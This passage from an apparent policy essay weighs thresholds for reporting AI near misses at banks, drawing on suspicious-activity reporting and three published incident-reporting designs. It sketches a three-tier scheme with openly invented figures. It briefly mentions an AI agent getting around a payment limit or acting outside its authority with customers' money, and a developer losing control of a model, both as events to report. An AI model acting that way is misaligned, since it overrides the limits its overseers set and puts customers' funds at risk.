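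The same effect could be severe for near misses. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 hypothetical events reveal a shared fault, and banks can judge which ones do with 90% accuracy. If they report only the events they think matter, the 20 analysts receive 900 important events and 9,900 false alarms, and can read them all. If the banks report everything to be safe, the analysts can read only a random 20,000 and find about 200 of the important events. Even with 70% accuracy, reporting selectively would let the analysts find about 460.

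Empirical evidence on over-reporting is mixed. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) studied Italy from 2009 to 2012, after the country asked banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk. False alarms probably increased, but the researchers infer that banks also missed fewer real cases. They cite earlier work that found over-reporting fell and report quality rose in the Netherlands after a similar change, while the reverse happened in the US.

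Pressure from supervisors does not always lead to low-quality reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Banks filed more suspicious transaction reports afterwards, especially if the authorities had then intervened in some way, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

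Investigators do use SARs, but usually to look up someone they already suspect. In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the cases that the US tax authority's criminal investigators opened had at least one report to FinCEN about the main subject, counting reports of large cash transactions as well as SARs. Only 11.7% of their investigations began with such a report. FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches of its data that year.

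A database can therefore be useful even if nobody reads most of it, provided people know what to search for. AI near misses have no suspect's name, but analysts could search by supplier and model version instead. If one bank reported a fault in version 4.2 of a refund agent, an analyst could find every other record that mentioned that version.

The volume of reports is still a problem. Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* attributes defensive filing mainly to fear of criticism from examiners, and quotes a tax investigator named Horton as saying, "If everything is important, then nothing is important." If that explanation is right, removing fines for unreported near misses would not stop banks from reporting too much unless examiners also stopped criticising reasonable decisions to leave an event out.

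US authorities have been trying to reduce this pressure. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes FinCEN's October 2025 guidance on documenting decisions not to file a report, and PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that firms don't have to document them. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) explains that in April 2026 FinCEN proposed judging firms' anti-money-laundering programmes more on whether they give law enforcement useful information and less on process. A Federal Reserve proposal from July would concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

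Filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) takes a bank little more than staff time, because the report describes a customer's behaviour. Banks have more reason to withhold near-miss reports, which describe their own failures. Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each SAR, but a fee on near-miss reports would further discourage banks from filing them.

Vague rules can also lead companies to underreport their own mistakes. Wei and Heim describe how US carmakers, unsure which documents about defects they had to hand over, denied that defects existed or gave misleading answers. One later voluntarily recalled vehicles for the problems the regulator had identified. Wei and Heim also cite a study of US state laws that exempted encrypted data from rules on reporting data breaches. Some companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the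 loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

If the threshold for reporting AI near misses is vague, a bank could report hundreds of trivial ones and still leave out an important one.

### Testing three published designs

Wei and Heim's framework sets out seven choices that anyone designing a system for reporting AI incidents has to make:

1. whether the aim is learning or accountability;
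2. who sends the reports and who receives them;
3. whether they concern safety, security or people's rights;
4. how close to harm an event must come;
5. whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
6. who knows the reporter's identity;
7. what the recipient does next.

The framework, which draws on Wei and Heim's review of nine industries, is a good checklist. For the blocked batch, it would prompt a supervisor to decide whether the supplier must report as well as the bank, a question that is easy to forget. But two supervisors could use it and still set very different thresholds. Wei and Heim say it is unclear whether an AI scheme should accept reports of any possible problem, list the reportable types, or define a threshold by outcomes, system behaviour or broken procedures. They also did not compare the costs and benefits of reporting.

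Their review does support having more than one threshold. National and international systems tend to focus on severe incidents, events that predict greater risks, and lessons for a whole industry. Local systems are better suited to problems of limited scope.

Gomez and colleagues come closer to a decision procedure, with eight criteria that include whether AI caused the event, whether it belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm was, and whether a near miss revealed a failure that could affect other systems or countries. A few types of event, such as a developer losing control of a model, can qualify without any harm. Of the ten incidents they tested, five qualified for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither.

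The near-miss criterion triggered one of the alerts. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. The database held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens for software. Little harm followed, but an attacker could have done much more with the same access.

These criteria give a sensible result in the refund example. The blocked batch would probably qualify for an alert if the supplier's update caused the fault and could reach banks elsewhere, but it would not if one employee's mistake caused it. Variant B might not qualify either, because its harm is too small to matter internationally. As with the cost rule, the outcome depends more on whether others share the fault than on whether the money went out.

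But a single bank usually cannot apply that test, because it cannot see its competitors' failures. Gomez and colleagues themselves warn that a threshold cannot work if it depends on data that nobody has. The bank would have to report what it knows about the cause and leave the supervisor to work out who else is affected.

The third design is specific to finance. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) proposes an international database of AI incidents in financial markets. Regulators would supply the records from the trade reports they already receive. An incident would qualify if AI-driven trades caused a price to deviate by more than 5%, or volume to differ from its 30-day average by more than 20%.

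The case for such a database is reasonable. Gupta and colleagues searched regulators' websites and found 20 algorithmic trading errors since 2010, none of which appeared in four existing AI incident databases. With trade data, regulators also don't have to wait for firms to report their own errors, much as radar can detect close calls that pilots never report.

The validation is weak. Twenty cases were too few to analyse, so the researchers used software to generate 2,999 synthetic incidents modelled on them. They found that the type of AI system affected trading more than the region did. But synthetic records contain no new information about real markets, so any pattern reflects the original 20 cases and the way the software imitated them. The statistical model also explained only 3% of the variation (R² = 0.03). The exercise shows that an analyst could run calculations on data in the proposed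 format, but not that the database would give early warning of a crash.

The threshold would exclude both versions of the refund fault, because refunds do not move market prices. It would also exclude a huge mistaken order that a trading limit stopped, although Gupta and colleagues suggest elsewhere that regulators could collect data on near misses in trading.

They also leave out dates and times to protect firms' confidential information. Without dates, ten failures on the afternoon of a supplier's update would look like unrelated events. A supervisor could keep the exact time in its own records and publish only the quarter.

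Two of the 15 proposed fields are well worth copying, though. They record whether a human was overseeing the system and whether a fail-safe was triggered.

### A three-tier scheme

The following scheme is an illustration with invented cut-offs. It combines the triggers because none works well alone. Under Regulation SCI, US exchanges already report urgent and minor events through different channels, and refineries sort events into four tiers but keep the lower two private.

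A bank would send a prompt report, within 24 hours, if:

- the event meets an existing harm threshold;
- no safeguard held and at least £100,000 went out;
- only one safeguard held, at least £100,000 was at stake, and other firms may share the fault;
- an agent got around a limit or acted outside its authority with customers' money or data.

A quarterly return would have one line for each cause. It would cover other near misses in which only one safeguard held and at least £100,000 was at stake, important safeguards that were not working, and faults that occurred three or more times in the quarter. Everything else would go into an internal log that the supervisor could inspect.

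| Event | Where it goes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked batch, caused by the supplier's update | Prompt report | Other banks may have the same update |
| Blocked batch, caused by the bank's own settings | Quarterly return | £1.8 million was at stake and one safeguard was left |
| Variant B | Prompt report | No safeguard held and £1.8 million went out |
| Variant C | Prompt report | The agent got around a limit |
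| Payment limit too high for 30 days, no bad batch | Quarterly return | An important safeguard was not working |
| 20 duplicate refunds go out once | Internal log | The loss is £3,000 and the fault is new |
| 30 duplicate refunds go out every day | Quarterly return from the third day, prompt report on the 23rd | The fault repeats, and the total then passes £100,000 |
| A reviewer corrects a routine draft | Internal log, as part of a monthly count | The check is working as designed |

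The first two rows depend on the cause, which a bank may not know within a day. The bank could send a provisional report and withdraw it if the supplier showed that no other customer was affected. The supplier could also file one full report for a fault that affected 300 banks, so that each bank only had to add its own losses and say which safeguards worked.

With the earlier invented figures, the scheme would fit the supervisor's capacity. Suppose 1% of the 100,000 events need prompt reports, and each quarterly return takes five times as long to read as a report. Reading the 1,000 prompt reports and 2,000 returns would take as long as reading 11,000 reports, and the supervisor has time for 20,000. Analysts could use the remaining time to read 9,000 log entries. If a return costs £5,000 to prepare and a log entry £50, firms would spend about £17 million a year, compared with £190 million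 for 100,000 full reports.

The obvious way to game the scheme is to log awkward events instead of reporting them. Inspectors could check for this by pulling log entries at random. If they examined 50 at one bank and found none in the wrong tier, they could infer from the rule of three that the bank had probably misfiled less than 6% of its entries. They would also need to compare the log with the payment system's records, since a bank could leave an event out of the log.

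A bank could avoid the £100,000 cut-off by setting its agent to send refunds in batches of £99,000. That might be an improvement, because smaller batches limit the damage from each mistake. It would do harm only if the bank treated 18 bad batches from one update as 18 separate faults, so the rule would have to add together losses with the same cause.

The scheme works less well for decisions about people. If a credit model wrongly rejects 500 applicants and a reviewer stops the rejection letters before they go out, no payment was at risk, and the bank would have to guess what a loan was worth to each applicant. A separate cut-off based on the number of people affected, such as 100, would be easier to apply. Discrimination might need a lower cut-off, because a model that treats a small group unfairly may affect few people in any one quarter.

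### What a useful record contains

Prompt reports and log entries should use the same fields, so that an analyst can search them together. The quarterly return could use most of them in summary form. Gupta and colleagues' 15 fields suit market data, but a bank's AI failures need a different set:

- **Timing:** when the fault began, when the bank detected it and when it first told anyone.
- **System:** the AI system's task, supplier, model version and most recent change.
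- **Authority:** what the agent had permission to do, and whether it went further.
- **Safeguards:** which failed, which held, which were out of action, and whether luck played a part.
- **Harm:** the money lost and the people affected, plus the full amount and number of people at risk if the last safeguard had failed.
- **Frequency:** how many times the fault occurred, and in how many decisions or transactions.
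- **Detection:** whether a person, an automated monitor or a customer noticed it.
- **Cause:** the bank's best explanation and how confident it is.
- **Follow-up:** what the bank changed, whether it tested the change, and whether it told the supplier.
- **Evidence:** where the logs are and how long somebody will keep them.

For the blocked batch, most of these fields would take a few words each. The bank would enter a three-hour fault in a refund agent after an update, no money lost, £1.8 million and 12,000 customers at risk, and a payment limit that worked. The bank might need longer to establish the model version, which is one of the most useful entries for finding the same fault at other banks.

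The form should not require a long explanation of why the bank chose one tier over another. US banks' experience with suspicious activity reports (SARs) suggests that staff can spend a lot of time defending decisions not to report, and other banks would learn nothing about the fault from those explanations.

### The case for keeping near misses voluntary

Wei and Heim found that near-miss systems are usually voluntary, while mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm. This makes sense because a supervisor will rarely discover an unreported near miss, so a duty to report one is difficult to enforce. Honest banks would bear the compliance costs and face questions, while less honest ones could ignore the rule at little risk. If reporting is mandatory, banks may also disclose only the minimum their lawyers will approve, whereas a bank that volunteers a report presumably has something it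 wants others to know.

The benefits are uncertain too. No study has shown that near-miss reports would reduce AI failures at banks, and the better results from American railways came from a voluntary scheme. A safe harbour might attract useful reports without a new duty. If it did not, a supervisor could add a duty later, which would be easier than removing one after banks had built systems to comply with it.

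However, Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. They recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports. Customers could report duplicate refunds or a loan refusal that made no sense, though not the blocked batch.

The cost rule supports the same conclusion. In the refund example, the first bank spends £1,900 on a report worth £162,000 to nine others, some of them its competitors. It may do so if it expects reports from them in return. But each bank would be better off receiving the others' warnings without sending any, and a voluntary scheme does not prevent this.

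Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting can change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a finding that requiring companies to report data breaches to US state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Those reports concerned breaches that had already happened, and the companies may have been worried about enforcement. A near-miss scheme that promised leniency would probably have less of that effect.

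Before deciding whether to make near-miss reporting compulsory, a supervisor could test how much voluntary reporting misses. It could require every bank to keep the internal log but make the quarterly return optional for near misses. After a year, inspectors could examine the logs at 20 randomly chosen banks that had sent nothing. If those logs contained shared faults that no other bank had reported, the supervisor would have reason to make the return compulsory. If they contained mostly local mistakes that the banks had already fixed, a compulsory return would add cost with little benefit.
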